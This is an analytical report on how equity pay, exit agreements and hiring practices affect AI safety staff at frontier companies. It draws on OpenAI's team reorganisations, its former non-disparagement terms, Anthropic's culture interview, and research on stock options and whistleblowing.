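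European employers also face more competition than they used to. According to Nolan, DeepMind made 49% of the research and advanced-engineering hires across Europe, Africa and the Middle East in 2022–23, but only 18.6% in 2025–26, as other companies expanded there. An engineer in London who might once have chosen between DeepMind and the public sector can now seek offers from several companies.

The AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, against a target of 140. That total includes lawyers, economists and people who promote the use of AI. The experts who led the drafting of Europe's code of practice for advanced models thought the office's safety unit alone needed 100 people. METR had 30 staff for a much narrower job. Pay is only one reason for the shortage. The European Commission hires slowly and tries to balance nationalities, which has left even senior posts empty. The AI Office also has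 no clear plan for getting the computing power it needs, which may put people off, while the British institute has priority access to national supercomputers.

Vacancies are a poor measure of the effect of pay. Fast-growing companies always have them, even when they pay well. Anthropic pays far better than any public body, but it had more than 500 open posts in August 2026, according to Fore, including over 60 in AI research and engineering. Some non-profits receive hundreds of applications for a single post and still cannot find anyone suitable, which suggests that a higher salary would help only if it attracted more experienced people.

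There seems to be no public count of the people frontier companies have hired away from METR, the British institute or the AI Office. Departures of senior safety staff from OpenAI are better documented. *三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住？* (苗, 2026), a Chinese article on turnover in safety teams, counts six senior safety leaders who left OpenAI in two years. Jan Leike and Andrea Vallone went to Anthropic, while Miles Brundage and Steven Adler went to work on AI safety at non-profits.

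So at least some people move from high pay to low pay. Brundage and Adler may have been able to afford this partly because of their years of pay at frontier companies, in which case the non-profits benefited from high salaries they cannot match. Lilian Weng, who once ran safety systems at OpenAI, instead co-founded a start-up. In the summer of 2026, Axios cited a report that she was returning to OpenAI to work on AI systems that help to build better ones, which would take her from safety to capabilities work. The moves of a few senior people can't show which route is most common, and reporters are less likely to notice a junior evaluator who leaves METR for a frontier company.

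### The reorganisation of OpenAI's safety teams

OpenAI has changed the structure of its safety work repeatedly since 2024.

| Date | Team | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Superalignment | OpenAI dissolved it after both its leaders left |
| October 2024 | AGI Readiness | The team ended when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned |
| February 2026 | Mission Alignment | OpenAI moved the staff to other teams |
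| July 2026 | All safety teams | They began to report to the new head of research and safety |
| August 2026 | Preparedness | The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it at the end of July, which OpenAI denies |

OpenAI set up Superalignment in 2023 to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people, and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. Leike, one of its two leaders, complained when he left that safety had lost out to products. AGI Readiness, the policy team under Brundage, worked on how prepared the company and the world were for much more capable AI.

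Mission Alignment may not belong in the list. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes the team's job as promoting OpenAI's stated mission, to ensure that very capable AI benefits everyone. The team had seven employees, and its leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's "chief futurist". Such a small team with a general brief could hardly have replaced Superalignment, which was promised a fifth of the company's computing power, although TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* treats it as Superalignment's successor.

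The July 2026 change affected far more people. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. Chen told staff that safety needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. According to 苗, he also wrote that safety work had become harder to coordinate because OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often.

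This argument is reasonable, but the new structure has the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom identified. One executive now answers for both research results, which are easy to see, and safety, which is hard to measure. If her bonus or reputation depends mostly on the models, she has a reason to favour them over safety when the two conflict. OpenAI has not published how it judges her, and the incentive would be much weaker if it judged her mainly on safety.

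A company spokesperson told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and described research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI that improves itself, all reporting to Saachi Jain. The Financial Times also described separate people in charge of separate risks, but its account differs from the company's on whether those people still form a team. The newspaper has not withdrawn its report. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led Preparedness for about five months, stayed at the company to study the effects of self-improving AI.

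None of the accounts gives pay as a reason for any of these changes. Superalignment and AGI Readiness ended in 2024, before the largest offers, and in both cases the leaders left first. Brundage went to a non-profit, so a rival's pay probably did not draw him away. In Leike's case, the public evidence points to computing power and the company's priorities more than to salary. OpenAI also did not save much on salaries, because it moved the Mission Alignment staff to other teams, and TNW found no sign that anyone on Preparedness had lost a job.

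Equity may have played an indirect part in the 2026 changes to Preparedness, which OpenAI called "streamlining". The company was preparing to list on the stock market, and employees with large shareholdings stood to gain from a successful listing. But Sam Altman had told staff throughout the company to drop side projects, and OpenAI also closed Sora, its video app. A company can make such cuts before a listing regardless of what it pays researchers. Pay competition is easier to see in OpenAI's hiring of Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026. His pay is not public, but frontier companies evidently compete for senior safety staff as well as for people who build models.

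### Anthropic's culture interview

Anthropic tries to find out why people want to work there. According to Mills, every candidate has a culture interview with an employee the company has chosen for the task. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. Candidates must also describe a moral dilemma they have faced and what they did about it.

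Some applicants remember the shares question as being about a crash in the share price, while others remember a more general question about safety decisions that might reduce revenue. A former employee said that Anthropic suggests questions to interviewers but doesn't fully script them, which would explain the difference. Two other former employees said the interview process did not originally include the question. Posts on Blind, a website where people discuss their employers anonymously, suggest that candidates were being asked it by 2025. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has said the company has held culture interviews "since day one", so the question may have been added to an existing interview.

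The timing would fit Dario Amodei's reported worry that newer recruits are joining for the money, though nobody has published evidence that they are less committed. Joining Anthropic was better evidence of commitment when its shares were worth little.

Asking applicants how they would feel if Anthropic abandoned its business for safety reasons is a weak substitute, because they can lie without consequence. If it happened, an employee who had welcomed the idea at the interview would lose as much as one who had objected to it. An honest answer, however, can hurt an applicant's chances. In an anonymous post on Blind, one person said they had told the interviewer that they would not be happy if the stock went to zero and that they wanted to stay ethical while building a lasting business. They thought the interviewer did not like the answer. This is only one account, but most people would be unhappy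 to lose millions of dollars, and a test that penalises them for admitting it favours those who are good at hiding it.

Coaching makes this worse. Some candidates spend more than $4,000 on it, according to Fore. The founder of one coaching company told Bloomberg that the cost makes sense when a new job raises a person's salary by $200,000. On those numbers, coaching pays for itself in the first year if it raises the chance of an offer by two percentage points, before counting equity.

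Suppose that 100 people reach the culture interview and 40 of them are committed to safety. Without preparation, 90% of the committed candidates and 30% of the others pass.

| | Committed candidates who pass | Others who pass | Committed share of those who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without coaching | 36 | 18 | 67% |
| With coaching | 36 | 48 | 43% |

If coaching raises the pass rate of the uncommitted to 80%, the interview is hardly better than picking candidates at random, which would give 40%. Much paid coaching consists of practice interviews with engineers, so it may help more with technical tests than with questions about values. But Axios has published the shares question, so candidates can prepare for it without a coach. A story about a moral dilemma is harder to fake, because the interviewer can ask for details that the candidate would have to make up.

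Candidates may also wonder how Anthropic would answer its own question. It lost government contracts after refusing to let the US military use its technology without limits, and it restricted access to Mythos, its most capable model for hacking. Mills notes that these decisions may not have cost it any revenue overall, since its Claude app became the most popular in the US app stores after the dispute with the military. So the public record does not show Anthropic making a sacrifice close to the size of the one it asks candidates about.

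Anthropic doesn't negotiate pay, according to Mills's source. This stops confident bargainers from earning more than their colleagues for the same work, but it also prevents candidates from showing commitment by accepting a lower offer.

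## Studies of stock pay and whistleblowing in other industries

Anthropic's interviewers ask applicants how they would feel if their shares became worthless, but applicants can only guess how they would behave if telling the truth cost them millions. Many employees of ordinary listed companies have faced a similar choice, with less money at stake, because they held stock options while their employers were misleading investors. Researchers have checked whether companies that granted more options had fewer whistleblowers.

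### Option grants during misreporting

A company that misreports its accounts usually exaggerates its profits, which raises the share price and makes its employees' options more valuable. Suppose an employee has options to buy 10,000 shares at $20 each and the inflated price is $30. She could make $100,000 by exercising them and selling the shares. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, found that share prices fell by 20% on average in the two days around a fraud's exposure. A 20% fall would reduce the price to $24 and her gain to $40,000, a loss of 60%.

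In *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) looked for signs that companies use this incentive to keep staff quiet. They collected 784 lawsuits in which shareholders accused 663 US companies of misreporting between 1996 and 2011. They compared these companies with every company in ExecuComp, a database of executive pay, that faced no such accusation, according to Athens CEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few Whistle-blowers* (2016). For each company, they measured the options granted to staff below the top executives as a percentage of all its shares. Posner's (2016) summary gives the averages.

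| Companies | Options granted to ordinary staff, as a share of all shares |
|---|---|
| Accused, before the misreporting | 2.17% |
| Accused, during the misreporting | 2.49% |
| Accused, after exposure | 1.67% |
| Control group | 1.62% |
| Accused, during the misreporting, with an employee whistleblower | 1.37% |
| Accused, during the misreporting, with no employee whistleblower | 2.44% |

Stock option grants rose by 15% when the misreporting began and fell by a third after exposure. Companies that avoided a whistleblower granted 78% more options than those that did not. Their staff also held more options in total, equal to 6.14% of all shares compared with 3.47%. One of the researchers told The Wall Street Journal, "Companies compensate you for not speaking up."

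(Morris (2017), in *Researchers Find Companies Issue More Stock Options When They’re Committing Fraud*, reports that the accused companies granted 14% more than companies that nobody had accused. The averages imply 54%. The lower figure is close to the rise over the companies' own earlier grants, so Morris may have confused the two comparisons.)

### Other explanations for the pattern

Call and colleagues argued that companies grant stock options to discourage whistleblowing and that the options have this effect. They called their evidence circumstantial because they could not observe why any employee spoke up or kept quiet. Sloan (2016), in *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, called it "largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects" and wanted more research to rule out other explanations. Frontier AI companies grant shares mainly to recruit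 and keep people, so only the second claim, about the effect on employees, is relevant here.

Some kinds of companies, such as fast-growing technology firms, may both grant a lot of options and misreport more often. The averages support this explanation. The accused companies granted 0.55 percentage points more than the control group before the misreporting and 0.87 points more during it, so nearly two-thirds of the gap already existed. Staff also keep options for years, so if the companies without whistleblowers had raised their grants only when the misreporting began, the gap in total holdings should be smaller than the gap in new grants, but both gaps are about 77% or 78%.

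Staff optimism might explain why option grants rose during the misreporting and then fell, which a lasting difference between companies can't explain. According to research that Scheetz, Wall and Wilson cite in *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, employers pay in options when staff are overly optimistic about the company, as they would be if its share price were inflated. A company that is short of cash may also have reasons both to pay in options and to exaggerate its profits. After the misreporting was exposed, fewer people would want the options. The fall could also reflect new US accounting rules in the mid-2000s, which made companies count options as an expense and led many to grant fewer.

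The share price alone does not explain the pattern. An inflated price lets a company give its staff the same value with fewer options, so grants should have fallen during the misreporting and risen afterwards.

Options would be a cheap but imprecise way to buy silence. At a company worth $3.5 billion, about the median in the sample that Dyck and colleagues studied, the extra 0.32 percentage points would be options on $11 million of shares, compared with a median of $34 million in fines and settlements. But split evenly among 5,000 employees, that would be options on about $2,250 of shares each, and most of those employees would know nothing about the fraud. The plan makes sense only if most of the extra options go to people who know, and we can't tell from company totals who received them.

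The link between options and whistleblowing matters most for AI companies, but it is also the easiest to explain in other ways. Only about a tenth of the accused companies had an employee whistleblower, so the comparison depends on roughly 66 companies. Many of those may have been in health care, where US law offers large rewards for exposing fraud against the government, and health care companies probably grant fewer options than technology companies. Culture could also explain the link. Athens CEO reports that companies with an arrogant culture were more likely both to misreport and to pay in stock, and one of the researchers added that people speak up less where the culture is poor. Staff at such companies might be too afraid to report fraud even if they had no stock options.

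The companies with whistleblowers also granted fewer options than the control group, so they were evidently not using options to buy silence. Options may well have kept some people quiet at other companies, but the study can't show how many.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Rank and File Equity Compensation Affects Earnings Management* (2019) describes research on companies that improve their short-term results by, for example, giving customers overly generous credit or producing more goods than they can sell. Companies did more of this when ordinary staff received more stock options. The link was stronger in companies with fewer employees, where each person has more influence on the share price, and weaker where more of the board was independent.

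Armstrong, Kepler and colleagues (2022), in *Rank-and-File Accounting Employee Incentives and Financial Reporting Quality*, used detailed records of how companies paid their accounting staff. Companies that paid them relatively well tended to publish better financial reports, but reports tended to be worse when more of the pay was contingent rather than fixed. If this holds for safety teams, a high salary would help but a large bonus would not. The study is correlational, though, and well-run companies may both pay their accountants well and publish better reports.

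### Experiments with restricted stock and options

Experiments avoid the problem of comparing different companies because researchers can present everyone with the same fraud and vary only the shares they hold. *The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards* (Rose, Brink and Norman, 2018) compared ordinary shares with restricted stock, which employees can't sell until they meet certain conditions. When whistleblowers could receive large rewards, managers with restricted stock were more likely to report the fraud than managers with ordinary shares. Without large rewards, restricted stock could discourage reporting.

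Shares that a person can't sell can sometimes encourage her to report a fraud. Suppose a manager with $10 million in shares discovers one. If she reports it now, the share price will fall by 10%, and there is a 50% chance that she will be dismissed and lose any unvested shares. If she keeps quiet, there is a 60% chance that the fraud will come out within four years anyway, and by then it will have grown enough to halve the price.

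| Her shares | Expected loss if she reports now | Expected loss if she keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Vested, and she can sell today | $1 million | $0, if she sells at once |
| Vested, but locked up for four years | $1 million | $3 million |
| Unvested for four years | $5.5 million | $3 million |

If she can sell her shares today, she can quietly avoid the loss. A lock-up prevents that, which gives her a reason to stop the fraud while it is small. Unvested shares also tie her to the company's future, but she loses them if she is dismissed, and in this example that loss matters more. A reward of over $2.5 million would change her decision, which may explain why restricted stock encouraged reporting only when rewards were large.

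A short lock-up has much less effect. If the risk of exposure is constant, there is an 11% chance that the fraud will come out within six months. Keeping quiet for those six months would cost her about $540,000 on average, compared with $1 million for reporting. With a one-year lock-up, keeping quiet and reporting would cost about the same. Anthropic's staff can sell in stages over roughly a year, so their lock-up may not give them much reason to report a problem early.

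The example assumes that she would sell while knowing about the fraud, which is illegal insider trading. In an experiment by Scheetz and colleagues, 65% of the participants whose options were about to vest said they would sell after discovering a fraud. Of the participants who were asked, 85% recognised that selling would be insider trading.

The experiment had 211 participants, mostly managers and executives, all of whom had been paid partly in options. They read about a department manager who finds that a superior is treating ordinary expenses as assets, which exaggerates profits. The manager gets about 80% of her yearly pay in options. The first options vested the next day for some participants and in four years for others. The shares were worth $30, and the options let her buy them at either $20 or $40. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to use an anonymous hotline.

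Average willingness to report was highest, at 6.04, when valuable options were about to vest. It was 5.80 when worthless options were years from vesting, and roughly 5.4 to 5.5 in the other two groups. So people with the most to lose immediately were the most willing to report, the opposite of what one would expect if options discouraged reporting. But the differences are small, and participants risked nothing by saying they would use an anonymous hotline.

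Scheetz and colleagues also surveyed a control group of 216 people without option pay. This group averaged 5.85 and the option holders averaged 5.69, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers took this as support for Sloan. However, 57% of the control group said they had held options at some point, so the two groups were more alike than they should be for this comparison.

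In a later study, *Restricted Stock is on the Rise* (2022), the same researchers found that a longer vesting period for restricted stock increased whistleblowing in public companies but reduced it in private ones. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 could therefore have changed how its staff respond to the same vesting schedule, although one experiment is weak evidence for that.

These participants lost nothing by saying they would report. In a laboratory test described in *Business Ethics in Organizations*, students playing employees had to give up real money to report a manager who kept funds meant for charity. Of 111 managers, 88 took the money, and 33 employees reported it. That is more than a third of the employees who could have reported a theft, though the sums they gave up were tiny compared with a researcher's equity.

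### Who exposed corporate fraud

Dyck and colleagues studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles on each to work out who first brought it to light. This was not always the person the press called the whistleblower. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee who became famous for her warnings.

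Someone other than the company exposed the fraud in 152 cases. Employees exposed about 17% of these, more than any other group. Short sellers exposed 14.5%, auditors 10.5% and the US Securities and Exchange Commission 7%. Employees, including safety researchers who work on unreleased models, learn about problems through their work, whereas outsiders have to search for them.

Of the 27 employees who exposed a fraud, ten concealed their identity. Fourteen of the other 17 said that their company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their job. Many said they would not expose a fraud again, and several had to move to another industry or town. Five of the 17 had sued for wrongful dismissal, and it is unclear whether their companies fired them for raising the problem internally or they exposed the fraud in revenge for being fired.

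Rewards seem to have made employees much more likely to expose fraud. Under US law, people who expose fraud against the government can collect 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. Such frauds are most common in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds there, compared with 14% in other industries. The gap remained after adjustment for regulation and the number of management layers in companies. Meritless lawsuits were also less common in health care, so the rewards did not seem to attract false accusations.

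Three employees in the sample received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million after waiting five to ten years. Such awards could be worth more than most AI researchers' equity, but the law provides them only for exposing fraud.

The study also tested whether employees with large option holdings behave like shareholders who want to protect their investment. It counted staff as investors at the quarter of companies with the largest average holdings, but this did not help to explain who exposed fraud. The result does not support the idea that options encourage reporting, and the test was not designed to show whether they discourage it. The threshold for a large holding was only $6,699 per employee. By the press estimates, the median Anthropic employee had about 1,500 times as much at the listing.

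*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) tracked up to 1,168 employees who had filed lawsuits alleging that the US government had been defrauded. More than a third said their company had fired them, and 21% reported no retaliation. Their later incomes were about 8.6%, or $6,500 a year, lower than those of colleagues of the same sex and similar age who held similar jobs. The expected reward was about $140,000, enough to replace the lost income for more than 20 years.

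These results suggest that whistleblowers usually suffer less than the earlier 17 cases implied. However, Dey and colleagues estimated income from the median in each person's neighbourhood, so a whistleblower who lost half her salary but kept her house would appear to have lost nothing. They also found that 52% of 89 people with online career profiles moved to a job at least as good as their old one, but people whose careers have collapsed are probably less likely to keep a profile up to date.

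For an AI researcher, the fall in salary might be a small part of the cost. An 8.6% cut to a $600,000 salary is about $52,000 a year, far less than the value of the unvested shares many would lose by leaving.

### Thirty notable whistleblowers

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, March 2026) is meant to help governments design a programme for people who report violations of AI rules. It covers 30 cases from 15 industries, dating from 1978 to 2020. Beri and Baker chose the cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers on Wikipedia and at the Government Accountability Project, a US organisation that supports whistleblowers. They spent 90 to 180 minutes researching each case, using interviews and news reports where possible.

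Only four of the 30 people (13%) reported anonymously, and two of those later had their identities exposed. Whistleblowing clearly harmed the careers of 13 people (43%). Including those for whom the evidence was unclear raises the figure to 57%. It helped the careers of 17% to 30%. Half first reported the problem inside their organisation, but at least 83% eventually went to somebody outside it.

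At least 87% of the whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive, while 27% had a financial one. Concern about the effect on their organisation seems to have discouraged only two. However, 43% of the cases involved government bodies, which have no shares, so this is weak evidence that whistleblowers don't worry much about a falling share price.

The sample includes nobody who kept quiet, so it can't show what makes people speak up. Suppose that 1,000 employees discover wrongdoing, 870 of them have strong moral views, and 30 report it. If 26 of the 30 have strong moral views, that is about 87% of the whistleblowers, the same share as among the people who stayed silent, so moral views would have made no difference. Similarly, finding that whistleblowers owned few shares would mean little unless we also knew how many their silent colleagues owned.

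Beri and Baker acknowledge that famous cases are unusual. People who hide their identity seldom become famous, and 37% of whistleblowers in the corporate fraud cases hid theirs, almost three times the share in the famous cases. Fame could distort the career figures in either direction, because a dramatic dismissal attracts reporters, but publicity can also lead to a new career as a campaigner. Even if the 30 cases were a random sample of all whistleblowers, 13 harmed careers would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 25% to 60%.

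### Fraud compared with AI safety concerns

Someone who reports a fraud can point to false accounts and a law that forbids them. But a safety researcher may believe that a planned release has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, while her colleagues put the chance at 0.1%. The release may be legal, and if nothing goes wrong, they still won't know who was right. Beri and Baker note that a potential whistleblower may find it hard to recognise even violations of AI rules, for example when she has to judge whether a system will be high-risk before anyone has used it.

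Stock could have a stronger influence when the facts are uncertain. An accountant who keeps quiet about false accounts knows they are false, but a researcher with $10 million in shares can sincerely come to believe that her colleagues' estimate of 0.1% is the better one. The company would then lose her objection without anyone deciding to suppress it, and a reward for speaking up would not help because she would no longer disagree.

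People may also be less supportive of a whistleblower when they can't see the harm. *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2017) found that financial rewards made people in a laboratory experiment more likely to report wrongdoing. Expecting others to judge them made participants more likely to report when the public could see the harm, but less likely when it could not. Warning about a disaster that has not happened, and may never happen, is closer to reporting harm the public can't see.

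Exposing a fraud nearly always lowers the share price, because the price was based on false accounts. A safety warning may not lower it, which weakens the financial reason to keep quiet. However, a researcher can still lose unvested shares if she is fired, and OpenAI's exit agreements once put even vested equity at risk.

AI researchers may also find a new job more easily than the corporate whistleblowers who had to leave their industries, unless their criticism applies to every frontier company.

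The research on generous credit and unsold inventory may be a better guide to AI than the fraud cases, because these practices are often legal and staff can disagree about whether they are unwise. The research also found that an independent board weakens the effect of stock pay. This suggests that safety researchers with large shareholdings would be more likely to resist a risky release if someone without such a stake could act on their objections.

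## Case reports of safety researchers who left

Until May 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to promise never to criticise the company if they wanted to keep the equity they had already earned. This made the link between stock pay and silence explicit. In studies of corporate fraud, that link can only be inferred from company averages.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI's staff at the time held units that entitled them to part of the company's profits, rather than ordinary shares, and they could sell these only in tender offers that OpenAI organised. Anyone who left lost their unvested units, which is normal. OpenAI's forfeiture terms were unusual because they also covered vested units.

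New OpenAI employees agreed to sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving or lose their units. Few people worried about this, because the phrase usually means that two sides give up the right to sue each other. When employees resigned, OpenAI told them again, in a letter obtained by Vox, that anyone with vested units was "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep them.

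Kelsey Piper first reported in Vox on May 17, 2024, that people who signed the release not only promised not to sue but also could not criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, or even admit that the agreement existed. Someone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, which Piper thought was probably worth millions of dollars.

In two cases that Vox reviewed, the documents expired after seven days rather than 60, which left little time to find a lawyer. Most former employees signed. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Piper's account of a man who declined the first agreement and took legal advice. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his equity and instead said it could prevent him from selling it. He could sell only in OpenAI's own tender offers, so he would have been left with units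 he could not turn into money.

Under terms like these, Ana would not have become independent when her shares vested. At the end of her fourth year, she had no unvested shares to lose by leaving, but she could have lost vested shares worth $1.4 million if she had refused to sign or had ever criticised the company. Two years earlier, she would have lost $600,000 in unvested shares by leaving and could have lost another $450,000 in vested ones by refusing to sign. Only the $150,000 she had received from the tender offer would have been safe.

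The day after Piper's first report, Sam Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had "never clawed back anyone's vested equity" and would not do so if people refused to sign. He also said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

Leaked documents cast doubt on these explanations. Business Insider reported that in April 2023 Altman signed the incorporation documents of the company that handles OpenAI's equity. Vox found that those documents gave OpenAI almost unlimited power to take equity back. The signature doesn't prove that Altman knew, because an executive may sign a long document without reading every clause. Kwon has less of an excuse, because he signed a letter that stated the condition in plain language.

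OpenAI's threat to cancel equity may have worked even if it never cancelled anyone's, because a company has nobody to punish when nearly everyone signs and keeps quiet. The threat's effect depended on whether people believed it, and this seems to have varied. In *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, which collects statements from former staff, one person who had signed said it had probably never occurred to them that OpenAI could take their equity. They later sold all of it to avoid a conflict of interest with METR's work, and a lawyer told them the whole agreement was probably unenforceable.

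On May 23, OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed its exit papers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was freeing most of them from the ban on criticism. OpenAI also removed the ban from its exit papers, and a spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company was "incredibly sorry" it had not done so sooner. People who left still lost their unvested units and had to keep the company's secrets.

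### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on AI governance at OpenAI from 2022 and resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly. He refused to sign the release, although he expected to lose equity that made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

If each doubling of wealth matters equally, as in the earlier examples, losing 85% of one's wealth has a weight of ln(1 ÷ 0.15), or 1.90. The researcher with $16 million in those examples faced a risk with a weight of only 0.20. To be in Kokotajlo's position, she would have to face a certain loss of $13.6 million.

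But if he had thought OpenAI was only 10% likely to carry out its threat, the weight would have been 0.19, about the same as hers. People deciding whether to sign therefore needed to know how likely the company was to act, and they had no past cases to go by.

Kokotajlo probably kept his vested equity, because OpenAI's May 23 promise covered people who had not signed and came before his 60 days could have run out. He refused without knowing that the company would back down, so his refusal is still good evidence that some people will object even when they stand to lose a great deal of money.

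He also wished he had left sooner. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that he had started to consider leaving before November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated Altman. So he stayed for at least five months after his doubts became serious. His equity may have contributed, but he did not say so in the interview. He thought he had learned useful things at OpenAI and had probably made a positive difference there.

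### Seven departures compared

Five other departures are documented well enough to compare with Kokotajlo's, though few of the accounts mention equity. Blank cells in the table mark points that the cited accounts leave unclear. For Josh Engels, who also left in 2026, the table gives only the year.

| Person and date of leaving | Role | Time there | Equity | Stated reason | Next employer | What they could say |
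|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, April 2024 | Governance researcher, OpenAI | About 2 years | Risked his vested equity | Lost trust in OpenAI to act responsibly | | Could criticise OpenAI but not reveal secrets |
| Jan Leike, May 2024 | Head of alignment, OpenAI | | | Products had taken priority over safety | Anthropic | Criticised OpenAI as he left |
| Joe Benton, August 2026 | Safety team, Anthropic | | | Competition makes companies neglect safety | METR | Criticised the whole industry |
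| Josh Engels, 2026 | | | | | | |
| Shaya Zarkesh, August 2026 | Head of a research infrastructure team, Anthropic | About 22 months | | Doubted that Anthropic made the world better off | | Criticised Anthropic three months later |
| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | Pretraining researcher, Anthropic | 4 months | Lost all his Anthropic equity, kept OpenAI equity | Feared that the race would end badly | | Criticised both companies |
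| David Robinson, by October 2026 | Led transparency work on the safety team, OpenAI | 3.5 years | | OpenAI's culture was not careful enough | | Criticised OpenAI in The Atlantic |

Leike made his criticism public by May 17, 2024, six days before OpenAI released former staff from their non-disparagement agreements. Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported it that day in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. Leike was still within the 60 days he had to sign an exit agreement and may not have signed one. OpenAI had not yet changed its exit terms, so he may have put his equity at risk by speaking.

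Leike's main complaint was about resources and priorities, and a higher salary would not have helped him do his research. Tech Brew cites a New Yorker report that Superalignment, the team he led with Ilya Sutskever, received 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the company's oldest hardware, instead of the promised 20%.

Benton announced his departure in late August 2026 and planned to explain it later. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he wrote that Coxon's resignation had made him want to say more right away. He thinks governments and the public will not act to slow AI while outsiders can't see what happens inside AI companies, and he chose METR because it provides an independent check. He probably took a large pay cut, since METR has no shares to offer.

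Robinson was more involved in OpenAI's formal safety process than any of the others. He led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. He argues that AI companies should run like nuclear plants (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026). In his view, OpenAI finds problems by trial and error and improves its safeguards afterwards, which "guarantees periodic failures" (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026), and those failures grow as the models become more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026).

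Robinson's essay appeared a day after The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers over their handling of sensitive information. Robinson could call the company's culture broken in a magazine, but a former employee who wants to prove such a claim may need documents that belong to the company. In *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese article about his resignation, 爱范儿 expresses frustration with a series of open letters and asks for real evidence that AI development needs to slow down. Even former employees who are free to criticise the company may be unable to share the evidence needed to persuade readers.

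### Jacob Coxon's four months at Anthropic

Coxon's resignation got the most attention, although he worked on pretraining rather than on a safety team. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Gizmodo reports that he joined OpenAI in 2023, worked on its GPT-4o model and moved to Anthropic in 2026.

He also did not accuse Anthropic of suppressing a finding. He told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with its competitors. He warned about the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." A pretraining researcher would not necessarily see how managers treat safety reviews, and four months is a short time to find out. His account is better evidence of how a well-informed employee judged the industry than of how Anthropic treats its safety staff.

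Coxon is the only one of the seven known to have left shortly before a vesting date. He would have reached the end of Anthropic's six-month cliff in early November, about two weeks before the company's shares began trading. His grant is not public, but one investor gave a range of $2 million to $4 million for research scientists at late-stage start-ups. If a grant of that size vested evenly over four years, he would have earned an eighth of it, or $250,000 to $500,000 in stock, by staying another two months, not counting any rise in the share price.

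This supports Coxon's statement that he meant what he said. Some people suspect that warnings about the power of AI are advertisements for the companies that build it. Coxon told Mills, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." But he still owned part of OpenAI, whose value could also rise if his warning convinced investors that AI would soon be extremely powerful.

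He criticized both companies and was somewhat kinder to Anthropic, even though his OpenAI equity could also have given him a motive to damage Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor. Fortune (2026) quotes his view that neither company was acting responsibly and that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes." He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks but felt they had to win the race.

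Before May 2024, a former OpenAI employee who published those words could have lost his vested equity. Coxon was therefore probably able to criticise both companies partly because of the earlier dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements.

### Whether equity delays exit and criticism

The events of May 2024 are the best evidence that equity can keep former employees quiet. Most people who left OpenAI signed a promise of lifelong silence about the company to keep equity they had already earned. Piper wrote that speculation about the resignations had spread because nobody who had worked at OpenAI was talking. Gizmodo reported that former staff were speaking out in large numbers within a week of her first report.

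The new exit terms can't fully explain this change. Leike criticised OpenAI before the company announced them, and so did Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher who posted her concerns on May 22. Krueger may have relied on Altman's public promise a few days earlier. Both of Superalignment's leaders had also just resigned, and journalists were looking for former employees to interview. Any of these could have encouraged people to speak. Still, the contract shows that OpenAI used equity to buy silence. The studies of corporate fraud haven't shown that companies did this.

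The evidence that unvested equity delays departures is weaker. People who wait for a vesting date should leave just after it, but once the cliff has passed, shares usually vest monthly or quarterly, so there is no obvious date to wait for. On an even four-year schedule, Zarkesh would have earned about 46% of an initial grant when he left and Robinson about 88%. Neither figure is evidence that they were waiting for a particular payment.

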